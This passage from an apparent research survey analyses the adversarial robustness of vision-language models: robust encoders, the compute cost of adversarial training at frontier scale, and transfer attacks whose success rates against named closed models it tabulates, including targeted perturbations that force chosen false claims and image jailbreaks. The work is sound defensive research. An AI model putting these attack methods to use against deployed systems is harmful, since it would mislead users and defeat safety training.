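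Malik and colleagues also tried defending ordinary CLIP without retraining it, by adding random noise to each image before the model processed it. This raised the similarity between the vectors of attacked and clean images from 0.53 to 0.71, and raised the model's scores under attack from near zero to about the level of robust models. The attacker in this test knew about the noise and averaged the attack over many noisy copies. Still, Malik and colleagues warn that the defence does not protect against an attacker who has full knowledge of it and adapts, so noise is not a substitute for adversarial training.

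### What robustness costs on clean images

All of these methods can lower a VLM's performance on ordinary images, and part of the loss depends on the perturbation budget used in training. Schlarmann and colleagues fine-tuned FARE at 2/255 and at 4/255. The average clean score was 76.2 for ordinary CLIP, 71.1 for FARE trained at 2/255, and 65.0 for FARE trained at 4/255. Under attack at 4/255, the two FARE versions scored 20.1 and 26.3, respectively. A developer who mostly worries about mistakes on ordinary images could reasonably choose the smaller budget, but only the encoders trained at 4/255 fully resisted targeted attacks at that strength.

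Large-scale pretraining makes the trade-off between robustness and clean performance much milder. In the tests by Malik and colleagues, FARE lost 12.8 points of clean caption score compared with ordinary CLIP, while AdvXLCLIP-L lost 4.2. Adversarial tuning of the VLM lowered the score another 4.0 points, to 92.1. On question answering, the two steps together lowered clean accuracy by about five points. More data could widen the gap between robust and ordinary training in the toy problems that Chen and colleagues studied, but for these VLMs, much larger datasets were associated with a smaller gap.

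Brief adversarial fine-tuning most harms a model's ability to read text in images. With FARE, clean accuracy on TextVQA fell from 42.9% to 31.0%, a loss of more than a quarter, while accuracy on VQAv2, which asks about everyday scenes, fell by about a tenth. Reading letters requires fine detail, which is also where attackers hide perturbations, so an encoder that learns to ignore small changes may also miss some of the text. For users who mainly give a VLM documents and screenshots, the loss would be larger than an average over datasets suggests.

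Robust encoders can also make a VLM describe things that aren't in the picture. POPE tests whether a model can tell if a particular object is present. Its F1 score, out of 100, penalizes both missed objects and false alarms. Malik and colleagues measured 86.4 for ordinary CLIP, 77.1 for FARE and 83.4 for AdvXLCLIP-L. Adversarial tuning raised AdvXLCLIP-L's score to 84.8, even though it lowered the caption scores.

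Wang and colleagues claim robustness at "little-to-no cost in clean data performance", but their comparisons don't properly test this. In their table of attack results, the VLM with ΔCLIP has a clean TextVQA accuracy of 42.7%, against 37.0% for the one with ordinary CLIP, but that CLIP encoder was a version for smaller images. In a separate set of tests against CLIP at 336 pixels, ΔCLIP was slightly behind, with 45.1% against 46.1% on TextVQA and 75.9% against 76.6% on VQAv2, even though it is the larger encoder. To measure how much adversarial training lowers clean accuracy, one would need an ordinary encoder of the H design trained on the same captions, and that encoder might well beat both.

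### Forcing a chosen sentence

Targeted attacks are a separate test, because a model may resist them even when an attacker can easily spoil its captions. Wang and colleagues tried to make their models write one of six sentences, such as a false claim that vaccines are dangerous, using ten COCO images per sentence and 5,000 attack steps. At 4/255, the attack always succeeded against ordinary CLIP and never against the adversarially trained encoders. At 16/255, the average success rate was 65.0% for FARE, 26.7% for TeCoA, 20.0% for ΔCLIP with VLM tuning at 4/255, and 3.3% for ΔCLIP with VLM tuning at 8/255.

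A low attack success rate can make a poor model look robust. Attacks at 16/255 succeeded less often against TeCoA than against FARE, but TeCoA's caption score on images attacked at 4/255 was only 65.2, compared with 80.4 for FARE and 113.3 for the ΔCLIP version tuned at the same budget. Wang and colleagues suspect that the TeCoA model relies less on the image, which makes it harder to steer but also less useful.

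Results also depend on how many steps the attack runs. In the same study, FARE resisted nearly all targeted attacks at 8/255. Malik and colleagues ran 10,000-step attacks on a FARE encoder with larger images, and those at 8/255 largely succeeded. Their models with AdvXLCLIP-L were much more resistant.

Perturbations at 16/255 start to become recognizable when they target the most robust models. Wang and colleagues noticed pieces of the target sentence appearing in the attacked images, although the attack only adjusted pixels to lower a loss. Attacks on robust classifiers similarly have to change features that people also use. For VLMs, this suggests that pixel-level robustness pushes attackers towards writing instructions into the image. This is a different weakness, and Wang and colleagues leave training against it to future work.

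### A larger language model remains untested

The encoder's training matters so much in these experiments that the size of the language model may seem unimportant. One result from Malik and colleagues supports this for attacks that spoil an answer. They computed attacked images on a LLaVA with one encoder and gave them to versions with other encoders but the same language model. Sharing a language model gave the attacker practically no help, since images that cut the COCO score of the ordinary CLIP version to 3.0 left the FARE version at 117.4, compared with 117.9 on clean images.

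A robust encoder also helps when it is connected to the language model in a different way. Malik and colleagues put AdvXLCLIP-L into OpenFlamingo, which feeds image information into the language model at several layers instead of placing it alongside the prompt. AdvXLCLIP-L did better there than both CLIP and FARE. But OpenFlamingo's language model has 7 billion parameters too.

A larger VLM with several encoders could lose this protection. When Malik and colleagues paired AdvXL-G with ordinary CLIP, the average score under attack at 4/255 over two captioning datasets and TextVQA fell from 53.6 to 12.7, close to the 10.0 of CLIP alone. Bhagwatkar and colleagues had found that perturbing one of two encoders can be enough to break a VLM, and a robust encoder evidently doesn't compensate for a fragile one. A developer who adds an ordinary encoder to improve clean performance would therefore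 have to make that encoder robust too.

The size of the language model could matter most in adversarial tuning of the whole VLM, because most of the weights this tuning changes belong to the language model. Howe and colleagues found that larger text models needed fewer rounds of adversarial training but more compute in total. A larger VLM might show the same pattern, and it might gain more than the few points that tuning added at 7 billion parameters. None of these studies repeated the tuning with a larger language model.

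## What adversarial training of a frontier-sized model would require

The adversarially trained VLMs described so far have language models of about 7 billion parameters. Whether a developer could adversarially train a frontier model depends partly on compute, which is fairly easy to estimate, and partly on requirements that are harder to quantify.

### The cost of one training step

Let a forward pass through the model cost 1 unit of compute. A full backward pass costs about 2 units: 1 to carry the gradient back through the layers and 1 to work out how each weight should change. An ordinary training step therefore costs 3 units. An attack step needs gradients for the pixels but not for the weights, so it costs only about 2 units. With K attack steps per image, followed by one training step on the attacked image, the cost relative to ordinary training is

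$$\frac{3 + 2K}{3} = 1 + \frac{2K}{3}$$

Adversarial training therefore takes 3 times the usual compute with three attack steps and 7.7 times with ten. If the software also computes the weight gradients during the attack and discards them, an attack step takes as much compute as a training step. The multiplier for K attack steps is then 1 + K, which is 4 for three steps and 11 for ten.

Bartoldson and colleagues report a multiplier of 9 for their ten-step recipe. The extra compute comes from their training loss, TRADES, which balances performance on clean and attacked images by comparing the network's outputs on both. The ten attack steps take 20 units of compute, and the attack also needs a forward pass on the clean image, which takes 1 unit. The loss then takes another 6 units for a forward and backward pass on both versions of the image. The total is 27 units, nine times the usual 3. They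 point out that reusing the clean output would save one forward pass.

Wang and colleagues write in *Double Visual Defense* that adversarial training often adds 5 to 10 times more compute, but they don't derive the figure. By the formula, a multiplier of 5 corresponds to 6 attack steps and a multiplier of 10 to 13.5. The ten steps common in work on CIFAR-10 fall within that range, but they trained their own encoder, ΔCLIP, with only two to four. Weighting ΔCLIP's three training stages by the number and size of the images gives a multiplier of about 2.7.

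### Three ways to add it to a frontier run

Suppose ordinary training of a frontier model takes 5 × 10²⁶ operations, the figure Epoch AI, a research organisation, estimated for xAI's Grok 4 in September 2025. Newer models may have taken more, but the percentages below don't depend on the total. The cases are illustrations, and the shares of compute for images and for the encoder are assumptions.

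| What the developer attacks | Extra compute, 3 attack steps | Extra compute, 10 attack steps |
|---|---|---|
| Every example, throughout training | 10²⁷ (200%) | 3.3 × 10²⁷ (667%) |
| Examples with images, if they take 10% of the compute | 10²⁶ (20%) | 3.3 × 10²⁶ (67%) |
| The vision encoder only, if it takes 1% of the compute | 10²⁵ (2%) | 3.3 × 10²⁵ (6.7%) |
| A late stage with a fixed budget of 0.001% | 5 × 10²¹ (0.001%) | 5 × 10²¹ (0.001%) |

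Attacking every example would take 10²⁷ operations. By the conversion that Bartoldson and colleagues use, that would keep 25,000 H100 processors busy for about three years, though training at lower numerical precision would be faster. The second row is more realistic because a pixel attack only makes sense for examples that contain images. Even then, a developer would give up a fifth of the compute for a frontier run, which could otherwise go toward a larger model or more data.

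Training only the encoder takes much less compute than training the whole model, but only if the attack's loss depends on the encoder's output alone. CLIP's contrastive loss and FARE's loss both meet this condition, so neither requires running the language model. If the attack targets the VLM's written answer, every attack step requires a forward and backward pass through the language model, even if the developer updates only the encoder. With three attack steps, that takes about 8 units of compute per example, only slightly less than the 9 for training the whole model.

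One percent of a frontier run's compute is also more than enough to adversarially train an image encoder of today's size. Training ΔCLIP's encoder this way took roughly 5 × 10²¹ operations, assuming it has about 630 million parameters. The run lasted about a week on a pod of TPU v4 processors. An encoder ten times larger, trained on ten times as many images, would need only about 0.1% of the frontier run's compute.

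The late stage has the same budget as ΔCLIP, 5 × 10²¹ operations. Howe and colleagues found that adversarial training with only 0.001% of pretraining compute made their text classifiers much harder to attack. But the late stage's budget wouldn't cover many images if each one had to pass through an entire frontier model. If ordinary training covers 30 trillion tokens and an image with its question and answer takes up 1,000 tokens, the late stage would cover about 100,000 images with three attack steps each, or 39,000 with ten. ΔCLIP's training processed 5.76 billion images with the same compute. A late stage could perhaps add a little robustness to a model whose encoder is already robust, but it seems far too short to make a fragile encoder robust.

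### Would a larger model need a larger share?

The 0.001% figure comes from models of at most 12 billion parameters, and the necessary share could change with size. Canale (2026), in *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws*, reanalysed the Pythia data from Howe and colleagues to find how much adversarial training brings the attack success rate below 10%. The compute needed grew as $N^{0.60}$ for a model with $N$ parameters, with a 95% interval of 0.42 to 0.78 for the exponent.

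At that rate, a model 100 times larger needs about 16 times as much compute for adversarial training, or between 7 and 36 times across the interval. Pretraining compute grows 100-fold, since all Pythia models were trained on the same amount of text. The ratio of adversarial training compute to pretraining compute would therefore fall to about a sixth of its value for the smaller model.

Extending this trend to a frontier VLM would be risky. The small and large Pythia models received very different amounts of adversarial training, and the data cover only text classification under one kind of attack. Canale also proves that fits on small models can underestimate the exponent for large ones. If the total effort is a sum of power laws, a term with a small exponent can dominate at first, but the term with the largest exponent eventually dominates. Some weaknesses that seem to take little effort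 to fix in a small model might therefore account for most of the effort in a large one. Canale makes no claim about which term dominates for current frontier models.

### Memory for gradients through the whole model

To compute a gradient, the hardware must keep each layer's intermediate results, called activations, until the backward pass reaches that layer. Attack steps need this memory even if the weights are frozen. The system can clear the activations after each step, so peak activation memory is about the same as in ordinary training, although a loss like TRADES roughly doubles it because it processes two versions of each image.

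Developers often save memory by discarding most activations and recomputing them during the backward pass. This adds about one forward pass to every step, so an ordinary training step takes 4 units of compute and an attack step takes 3. The multiplier becomes 1 + 3K/4, which is 3.25 for three attack steps and 8.5 for ten. An ordinary training step also takes a third more compute than it would without recomputation, so total compute rises by more than the increase in the multiplier suggests.

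Low-rank updates reduce the memory for the weights' gradients and the optimizer's state. The standard method, LoRA, freezes a weight matrix $W_0$ and trains two narrow matrices $A$ and $B$, so the layer uses $W_0 + AB$. If $W_0$ is 4,000 by 4,000 and the rank is 10, the developer trains 80,000 parameters instead of 16 million.

Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Adversarial Robustness of Vision-Language Models through Low-Rank Adaptation*, measured how much time and memory low-rank adaptation saves in adversarial training. They trained BLIP, a small VLM, with AdvLoRA, which updates 2.8 million parameters instead of 223 million. Training still took 94% of the time and 85% of the memory of full fine-tuning.

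The compute formula explains most of this. Freezing the original weights removes about 1 unit from the training step and nothing from the attack. With the three attack steps that Ji and colleagues used, compute falls from 9 units to 8, or 89% of the original, and plain LoRA took 91% of the time. In ordinary training, freezing the weights would save about a third. AdvLoRA takes slightly longer than plain LoRA because it first clusters the original weights to get better starting values for A and B.

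Those starting values seem to matter. On matching COCO images with captions, the average recall under attack was 76.1 with AdvLoRA, 73.7 with full adversarial fine-tuning and 57.7 with plain LoRA. Plain LoRA scored 58.4 without adversarial training, so the training didn't make it more robust. AdvLoRA also beat plain LoRA on a version of BLIP-2 with a 2.7-billion-parameter language model, by 85.5 to 82.3 on a different dataset. However, all of these tests used a budget of 1/255, much smaller than the 4/255 or 8/255 in most VLM experiments, so they don't show that low-rank updates would be enough at the larger budgets.

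### Cheaper ways to make training examples

Since the attack accounts for most of the compute, reducing the attack's compute saves more than training fewer weights. Starting training with small images and weak attacks has saved the most so far. Wang, Li and colleagues (2024) trained AdvXL this way in *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale*. A vision transformer, the usual design for encoders, cuts an image into patches and processes each patch as a token. Halving an image's height and width leaves a quarter of the patches, and so takes about a quarter of the compute.

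In a test on ImageNet with a small encoder and a perturbation budget of 4/255, accuracy under attack was 52.5% after a long training stage on images of 112 by 112 pixels and a short one at 224 by 224. Training at full size throughout gave 54.5%. Hiding three quarters of the patches at random, instead of shrinking the images, saved the same compute in the long stage but gave only 46.5%. Using one attack step or three in the long stage gave the same 52.5%.

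The short final stage can't be skipped. Without it, the encoder trained on small images reached only 39.3% accuracy under attack. The final stage made a tenth as many passes over the data as the first but used about 60% as much compute, because it used larger images and three attack steps. For their largest encoders, Wang and colleagues estimate that using full-sized images and strong attacks throughout would have taken about 20 times as much compute.

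A frontier VLM might benefit less from this method because shrinking images reduces the number of image tokens but not the number of text tokens. Small images also make it harder for the model to learn to read documents and screenshots, so the final stage may have to be longer for those uses.

Gradient reuse dates back to at least 2020, when Gan, Chen and colleagues introduced a method called VILLA in *Large-Scale Adversarial Training for Vision-and-Language Representation Learning*. They describe it as the first known large-scale effort at adversarial training for vision-and-language models. At each attack step, VILLA computes gradients for the perturbation and the weights in the same backward pass. It adds up the weight gradients over K steps and then updates the weights once. The model therefore learns from K perturbed versions of each example, whereas standard adversarial training uses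 only the final version.

"Free" adversarial training doesn't necessarily reduce compute. Each of its K steps takes 3 units, so the multiplier over ordinary training is K, and Gan and colleagues give the same figure. At K = 3, this matches the standard method of adversarial training. At K = 10, the multiplier is 10, compared with 7.7 for the standard method. However, the developer gets more training signal from each batch, which might allow training on fewer batches.

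VILLA also differed in purpose, because Gan and colleagues used it to improve accuracy on clean data. For their large model, accuracy on VQA, a visual question-answering benchmark, rose from 74.0% to 74.9%. VILLA perturbed word vectors and the features of image regions. Those features came from a fixed object detector, which the training didn't protect, so the gains are little evidence of robustness to attacks on pixels. But one of their ways of saving compute could apply to frontier models. They used adversarial training only for the last 75,000 of the large model's 500,000 pretraining steps, which lowers the average multiplier from 3 to 1.3.

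Perturbing a model's internal activations can also save compute, because the attack only has to run through the layers after the perturbation. Perturbing them halfway through the network cuts the compute for each attack step by about half, so three steps double the compute needed for training instead of tripling it. The saving should be larger for text, where perturbing activations also avoids GCG's search through candidate tokens.

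For images, the limit on activation perturbations is hard to choose because it doesn't correspond to a limit on pixels. If the limit is too small, training misses the large changes that a faint pixel pattern can cause in an ordinary CLIP encoder's output. If it is too large, the model may have to withstand activations that no allowed image could produce, which could waste capacity and harm clean performance. A robust encoder should reduce this problem by limiting how far an attacker can move the activations.

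### Which attacks, and on which data

Adversarial training requires the developer to choose which attacks to train against, because the protection may not extend to others. For a VLM, the choices include the perturbation budget, the number of images the attacker can alter, the prompt that accompanies them and the answer the attacker wants. For video, Ji and colleagues attacked only a fifth of the frames, and an attacker who could alter every frame might do considerably more damage.

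Some protection does carry over between similar attacks. Wang and colleagues trained AdvXL only against attacks that cap the change to each pixel value. They then tested it against attacks that cap either the overall length of the perturbation or the sum of all changes, which allow larger changes to some pixels. The largest encoder's accuracy on ImageNet was 71.0% under the kind of attack used in training, 70.4% under the cap on length and 46.7% under the cap on the sum. The last two figures are about 13 to 14 points above the previous best results for models trained in the same way. All three attacks make limited changes to pixel values, so the result gives little reason to expect protection against misleading text written into an image.

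AdvXL also gives a rough idea of how much data a larger model needs. When trained on ImageNet's 1.3 million images, the H encoder was no more robust than the smaller L encoder (54.8% against 55.0% accuracy under attack), even though training it took more than three times as much compute. When the researchers added a larger version of ImageNet with 13 million images and trained for longer, H reached 60.5% and L 58.3%. With a billion web images, H reached 68.2%, with no sign of a plateau. The runs also differed in image size and attack steps, so they don't cleanly measure the data requirement, but they suggest that a developer who makes a robust model larger should also add varied images.

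Frontier developers probably have enough images, but they may find it harder to get enough adversarial examples of the tasks users care about, such as reading forms or operating a computer from screenshots. ΔCLIP did poorly on satellite images, which suggests that even a billion web images can include too few from an important domain.

### A robust encoder, or a substitute for one

Two groups found that adversarial training of a whole VLM fails if it starts from an ordinary CLIP encoder. A developer with a finished frontier model may therefore have to train a robust encoder first and then retrain the language model to work with its output. FARE would avoid the retraining but gives less robustness. Training the encoder costs little compared with the frontier run, so most of the expense could come from adapting and testing everything built on top of it.

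In a model without a separate encoder, image patches enter the main network almost directly, so there is no small network to make robust in advance. An attack that targets the model's answer has to be computed through the whole model. Wang and colleagues limited ΔCLIP and the VLMs built on it to CLIP-based designs and left other architectures to future research.

One possible substitute, which seems untested at this scale, is to treat the first layers of the main network as an encoder. The developer could attack the image to change the activations after, say, the first tenth of the layers, then train those layers to keep the activations close to their values for the clean image. Each attack step would take about 0.2 units of compute, so ten steps would add only two thirds to the compute of an ordinary training step. As with FARE, the original activations would limit how well this works. Those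 layers also process text, so the training might disturb the model's language ability.

### How much clean performance to give up

A developer also has to decide how large a loss on ordinary images is acceptable. In the ΔCLIP experiments, adversarial training lowered scores more on some broad tests of visual ability than on simple questions. On MME-Perception, which covers many kinds of visual recognition, the LLaVA model scored 1,511 with ordinary CLIP and 1,442 with ΔCLIP. Adversarial tuning of the VLM lowered this to 1,399 at a budget of 4/255 and to 1,326 at 8/255, which is 12% below the score with ordinary CLIP. Accuracy on ScienceQA's science questions fell only from 69.6% to 67.0%.

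Frontier developers compete on benchmarks where a few points can change the ranking, so losses like these could deter them more than the cost of training a robust encoder. To measure the loss exactly, they would have to train a second full-scale model without attacks, which would cost far more than training the robust encoder. They would probably have to estimate the loss on smaller models instead, without knowing whether the estimate holds at full scale.

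A developer could limit the loss by using a robust model only for images from untrusted sources and the ordinary model for the rest. But it would then have to maintain two models and decide correctly which images to trust.

### What a developer would have to disclose

Howe and colleagues call adversarial training an industry-standard way to improve robustness and expect frontier developers to combine it with other defences, such as models that screen inputs and outputs. But they are discussing language models. For a VLM, adversarial training can also mean training it to refuse harmful prompts or ignore instructions hidden in a web page, without using any perturbed images. So if a developer reports adversarial training in a system card, the document that describes a model's tests and risks, that doesn't establish that the model can withstand PGD.

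To compare a frontier model with the VLMs in published experiments, outsiders would need to know the perturbation budget, the number of attack steps, whether the attack targeted the encoder or the final answer, and which weights the developer updated. They would also need to know the compute used and the clean scores before and after adversarial training. The Foundation Model Transparency Index found that companies disclose little even about training compute, so outsiders can't tell whether a good result in a black-box test comes from adversarial training or something else.

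## Tests of closed frontier models

Outsiders can't run PGD on a closed model, so most evidence about the robustness of closed frontier models comes from transfer attacks that use small open models as surrogates.

### What a transfer test can show

If a transfer attack succeeds, the target model has a weakness, at least for that image, prompt and perturbation budget. If it fails, the attack may simply have been too weak. To put this more exactly, let v be the share of images for which some perturbation within the budget would achieve the attacker's goal. No attack can succeed on more images than that, so

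$$v \ge \max_a \mathrm{ASR}_a$$

where $\mathrm{ASR}_a$ is the success rate of attack a. Suppose researchers try three attacks on a closed model, and these succeed on 5%, 20% and 30% of images. Then v is at least 30%, but it could also be 100%.

This also affects comparisons between models. If the best known attack succeeds on 30% of images against model A and on 60% against model B, A may be more robust, or it may just resemble the surrogates less.

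White-box attacks can miss the worst case too, but a researcher with the weights can add steps or restarts and check whether the target's loss keeps changing. In a transfer attack, extra steps improve the result on the surrogate but may not affect the target. A closed system may also resize or compress an image before the model sees it, which can remove part of the perturbation.

### From early open models to GPT-4V

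In 2023, Zhao and colleagues tested transfer attacks on five open models: LLaVA, MiniGPT-4, BLIP-2, UniDiffuser and Img2Prompt. They tried to make each model give a false description of an image, and scored its answers by their similarity to the attacker's chosen text. The attacks often worked. In one example, MiniGPT-4 described a robot playing in a field that wasn't in the picture, and kept describing the false scene when asked follow-up questions. But LLaVA uses a CLIP encoder, and CLIP was one of the surrogate models used to create the attacks, so it was unclear whether less similar models would make the same mistakes.

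In the same year, another group computed adversarial images with a perturbation budget of 16/255 to fool Bard, Google's chatbot at the time. *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness* (Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues, 2025) reports that the images also fooled GPT-4V, OpenAI's first widely available model with image input, 45% of the time.

Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues (2024) reported a more reassuring result in *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models*. A jailbreak image is meant to make a model comply with harmful requests it should refuse. The researchers tested more than 40 open VLMs, including 18 they built for the purpose, with language models of about 2 to 13 billion parameters. The images always worked on the models they were designed to attack and almost never on any other model. Sharing a vision encoder or a language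 model made no difference, and neither did safety training of the language model. The images transferred only between nearly identical models, and even then the transfer was usually partial.

The results from Schaeffer and colleagues are weak evidence about closed frontier models, because the team didn't test any. They also say only that they largely failed to find transferable attacks despite serious efforts, not that none exist. That caution was sensible, because *Toward Universal and Transferable Jailbreak Attacks on Vision-Language Models* (2026) has since reported image jailbreaks that work on other models.

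### Why false descriptions transfer more easily

False descriptions and jailbreaks require different things of an image, so the results on them can both be right even though they seem to conflict. For a false description, the image's vectors only have to resemble those of another scene. Encoders trained on similar photographs and captions tend to place the same pictures close together, so an image that one encoder places near pictures of elephants may end up near elephants in another. The language model then describes the scene that the vectors represent, as it normally would, and its training gives it no reason to refuse.

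A jailbreak has to make the language model write something it was trained not to write. Whether it succeeds depends on how that model responds to unusual vectors, which seems to vary a lot even between closely related models. Schaeffer and colleagues found that an image computed on one version of a VLM became less effective as that VLM was trained further on the same data. If a little extra training weakens the effect, it isn't surprising that the effect rarely carries over to another developer's model.

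This explanation fits the results, although nobody seems to have tested it directly by pursuing both goals with the same images, surrogates and targets. A model that resists jailbreak images may still be easily made to describe pictures falsely.

### Seven attacks on 24 models

In *One Attack to Fool Them All*, the broadest recent test, Nie, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran seven transfer attacks on 24 VLMs, ten of which they class as "frontier commercial" and fourteen as "widely used". They took 1,000 photographs from a 2017 competition on adversarial attacks and paired each with a random target image from COCO. Each attack perturbs the photograph to try to make the model describe the target image instead. The perturbation budget in the main test was 16/255, twice the 8/255 common in white-box tests of open VLMs.

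To judge success, the researchers had the tested model describe both the perturbed photograph and the target image. An AI judge then rated the similarity of the two descriptions from 0 to 1, and scores above 0.5 counted as successes. In one example, several models described a perturbed photograph of an ostrich as people riding an elephant through a river.

The table gives the average success rates in percent. O-Attack is the researchers' own method, and the other six come from earlier work.

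| Attack | Ten frontier commercial models | Fourteen other models | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| COA | 0.6 | 0.5 | −0.1 |
| AnyAttack | 2.1 | 2.7 | 0.6 |
| M-Attack | 36.2 | 49.1 | 12.9 |
| FOA-Attack | 44.0 | 54.0 | 10.0 |
| MPCAttack | 64.6 | 71.5 | 6.9 |
| M-Attack-V2 | 65.5 | 69.6 | 4.1 |
| O-Attack | 77.1 | 81.7 | 4.6 |

The two weakest attacks provide a rough check on the judge. They almost never succeeded, so the judge evidently doesn't give high scores to descriptions of unrelated pictures.

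The results also show that a failed attack can be misleading. M-Attack succeeded on 17.0% of images against Step 3.7 and 29.1% against GPT-5.4, which might have passed for reasonable robustness. With the same surrogates and budget, O-Attack succeeded on 70.6% and 77.2%. The improvement didn't come from more computation, since O-Attack took about four minutes per image on one consumer graphics card, slightly less than FOA-Attack. The attacker runs only the surrogates, so the computation needed doesn't depend on the target model's size.

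The surrogates were three CLIP encoders, all small by frontier standards. The way closed frontier models process images evidently doesn't differ enough from CLIP's to protect them at this budget.

### How large is the frontier advantage?

M-Attack's success rate was 12.9 points lower on the frontier group than on the other models. Under O-Attack, the gap was only 4.6 points. Much of the frontier models' apparent robustness under M-Attack, the older attack, came from that attack's weakness.

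However, the gap shrinks partly because success rates can't rise above 100%. M-Attack failed on 63.8% of images against the frontier group and 50.9% against the other group, while the newer O-Attack failed on 22.9% and 18.3%. In both cases, the frontier group resisted about 25% more images than the other group. O-Attack therefore reduced both groups' resistance by about the same proportion and did not eliminate the difference between them.

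A bigger problem is that the groups aren't sorted by size. Nie and colleagues describe four of the ten frontier commercial models as open-weight: Qwen 3.5, Kimi K2.5, GLM-4.6V and MiMo V2.5. Their list of versions shows that "Gemini 3.1" is Flash-Lite, a light version, and "Claude 4.6" is Sonnet, not the larger Opus. The fourteen other models include Llama 4 Maverick and Mistral Medium 3.5, neither of which is small.

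Nine of the fourteen have at most 12 billion parameters, so their published results allow a rough comparison by size. M-Attack succeeded on an average of 53.9% of images against these nine models and 37.6% against the other fifteen, whose sizes are larger or undisclosed. For O-Attack, the averages were 86.9% and 75.4%, respectively. The gap between the groups is smaller under O-Attack (11.5 points, compared with 16.3 under M-Attack), but O-Attack still failed nearly twice as often against the larger or undisclosed models (24.6% of images versus 13.1%). In this comparison, small open models seem more vulnerable, even to the strongest attack.

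That doesn't establish that size is the reason. LLaVA v1.6, which has a CLIP encoder like the surrogates, was the most vulnerable model, at 95.5%. If small open models resemble the surrogates more than frontier models do, transfer attacks will make frontier models look more robust even if they aren't. O-Attack also succeeded less often on Gemma 3, which has 12 billion parameters (71.4%), than on GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite.

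### A second set of measurements

In *Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs*, Jia, Qin and colleagues (2026) ran a similar test with a cleaner division between open and closed models. They attacked six open and six closed models at 16/255, with 1,000 image pairs per model, and reran several of the same older attacks. Their new attack differs from O-Attack.

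In their results, attacks again succeeded less often against the closed models than against the open ones, and the size of the gap again depended on the attack. M-Attack succeeded on 59.2% of images against the open models and 34.8% against the closed ones, a gap of 24.4 points. The newest attack succeeded on 86.3% and 75.0%, a gap of 11.3 points.

Jia and colleagues also tested two open model families at two sizes each, which comes closer to testing the effect of scale. For Qwen2.5-VL, size made almost no difference. M-Attack succeeded on 56.9% of images at 7 billion parameters and 57.1% at 72 billion, while the newest attack succeeded on 82.1% and 82.3%. This fits the earlier evidence that such attacks mainly disrupt the vision encoder.

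M-Attack succeeded on 44.0% of images against the 78-billion-parameter InternVL3 and on more than 60% against the 14-billion version, so the larger model looked much more robust. That advantage disappeared with the newest attack, which succeeded on 87.1% of images against the larger model and between 86% and 91% against the smaller one. Both attacks used the same surrogates, including a 1-billion-parameter InternVL3 model, so the choice of surrogates can't explain the difference between their results. Two model families are too few for a general conclusion, but neither gives much reason to think that scaling up a model protects it against strong transfer attacks.

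The exact percentages are less reliable than the overall pattern. The two groups of researchers tested some of the same attacks on the same closed models at the same budget and got quite different results:

| Attack and target | Nie and colleagues | Jia and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| M-Attack, GPT-5.4 | 29.1% | 21.9% |
| M-Attack-V2, GPT-5.4 | 46.5% | 38.3% |
| M-Attack, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 42.8% | 42.5% |
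| M-Attack-V2, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 76.4% | 63.0% |
| M-Attack-V2, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 66.7% | 50.6% |

With 1,000 images, the sampling error is about 1.5 points, so chance alone can't explain gaps of 13 or 16 points. Jia and colleagues chose their own surrogates for the older attacks, drew their own target images, and may have tested slightly different versions of the models. Differences in method can therefore shift results by more than the 4.6 points that separate the two groups of models under O-Attack.

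### Smaller changes and different questions

A budget of 16/255 is fairly generous to the attacker, and success rates drop sharply when it is lowered. Nie and colleagues found that O-Attack's average success rate on six of the frontier models was 81.4% at 16/255, 67.3% at 12/255 and 47.7% at 8/255. M-Attack's rate fell from 39.7% at 16/255 to 12.2% at 8/255.

About half of the attacks on frontier models failed at the smallest budget, but this rate isn't comparable with the white-box results for LLaVA at 8/255, where the attacker could optimize the image against LLaVA itself.

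The perturbation budget can also change which model looks safest. At 16/255, GPT-5.4 was the most resistant of the six, with an attack success rate of 77.2%, compared with 79.7% for Kimi K2.5. At 8/255, the rates were 52% for GPT-5.4 and 25% for Kimi K2.5. The results at 8/255 and 12/255 are all whole percentages, which suggests about 100 images per model and a sampling error of four to five points. The 27-point difference is too large to dismiss as chance, but smaller differences at these budgets may well be due to chance.

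The choice of images also affects results in small samples. On a set of 100 pairs, the newest attack by Jia and colleagues succeeded 85.5% of the time against six closed models, compared with 75.0% on the full 1,000. Two older attacks also did about ten percentage points better on the 100 pairs, so these images were probably easier to attack.

A targeted attack can lower a model's accuracy even when it fails to produce the intended false description. Nie and colleagues used 300 images from VQAv2 to test whether six frontier models could still answer ordinary questions about attacked pictures. Average accuracy was 60.7% on clean images, 29.3% under M-Attack and 16.1% under O-Attack. M-Attack produced the intended description on only about 40% of images with these models, yet it halved their accuracy. Judging a model only by the success rate of targeted attacks therefore makes it look more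 reliable than it is. In the same study, attacked images also made two commercial models much worse at recognizing unsafe pictures.

Most of the tests used the developers' APIs, but *Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?* (2026) gives examples from the browser versions of GPT, Gemini and Claude. In one, all three described a dog where the original picture showed a panda. The examples were selected, so they show that the error can happen in the browser versions, but not how often it does.

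### Newer models and stable rankings

Jia and colleagues extended their test to more recent models in August 2026. The table compares successive models from three developers under an older attack and the newest one, on the same 1,000 image pairs.

| Model | MPCAttack | Newest attack |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 39.0% | 67.2% |
| GPT-5.5 | 45.3% | 69.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 31.5% | 61.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 72.4% | 82.2% |
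| Claude Opus 5 | 68.3% | 75.6% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 67.3% | 77.6% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 71.3% | 81.2% |

OpenAI's and Anthropic's models became slightly more resistant over these releases, and Google's slightly less. General progress in capability evidently didn't make the models robust. A developer's more capable model wasn't always safer, either. Claude Opus 4.8 was more vulnerable than Claude Sonnet 4.6 to all five of the stronger attacks tested. The newest attack succeeded 82.2% of the time against Opus and 74.4% against Sonnet.

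Under MPCAttack, the Claude and Gemini models in the table looked about twice as vulnerable as GPT-5.4 or GPT-5.6 Sol. The differences were much smaller under the newest attack, although the order of the developers stayed roughly the same. The order was also fairly stable in the larger test by Nie and colleagues, where the rank correlation between the M-Attack and O-Attack results for all 24 models works out at about 0.88 (1 would mean an identical order). Grok was one exception, falling from eighth most resistant to seventeenth.

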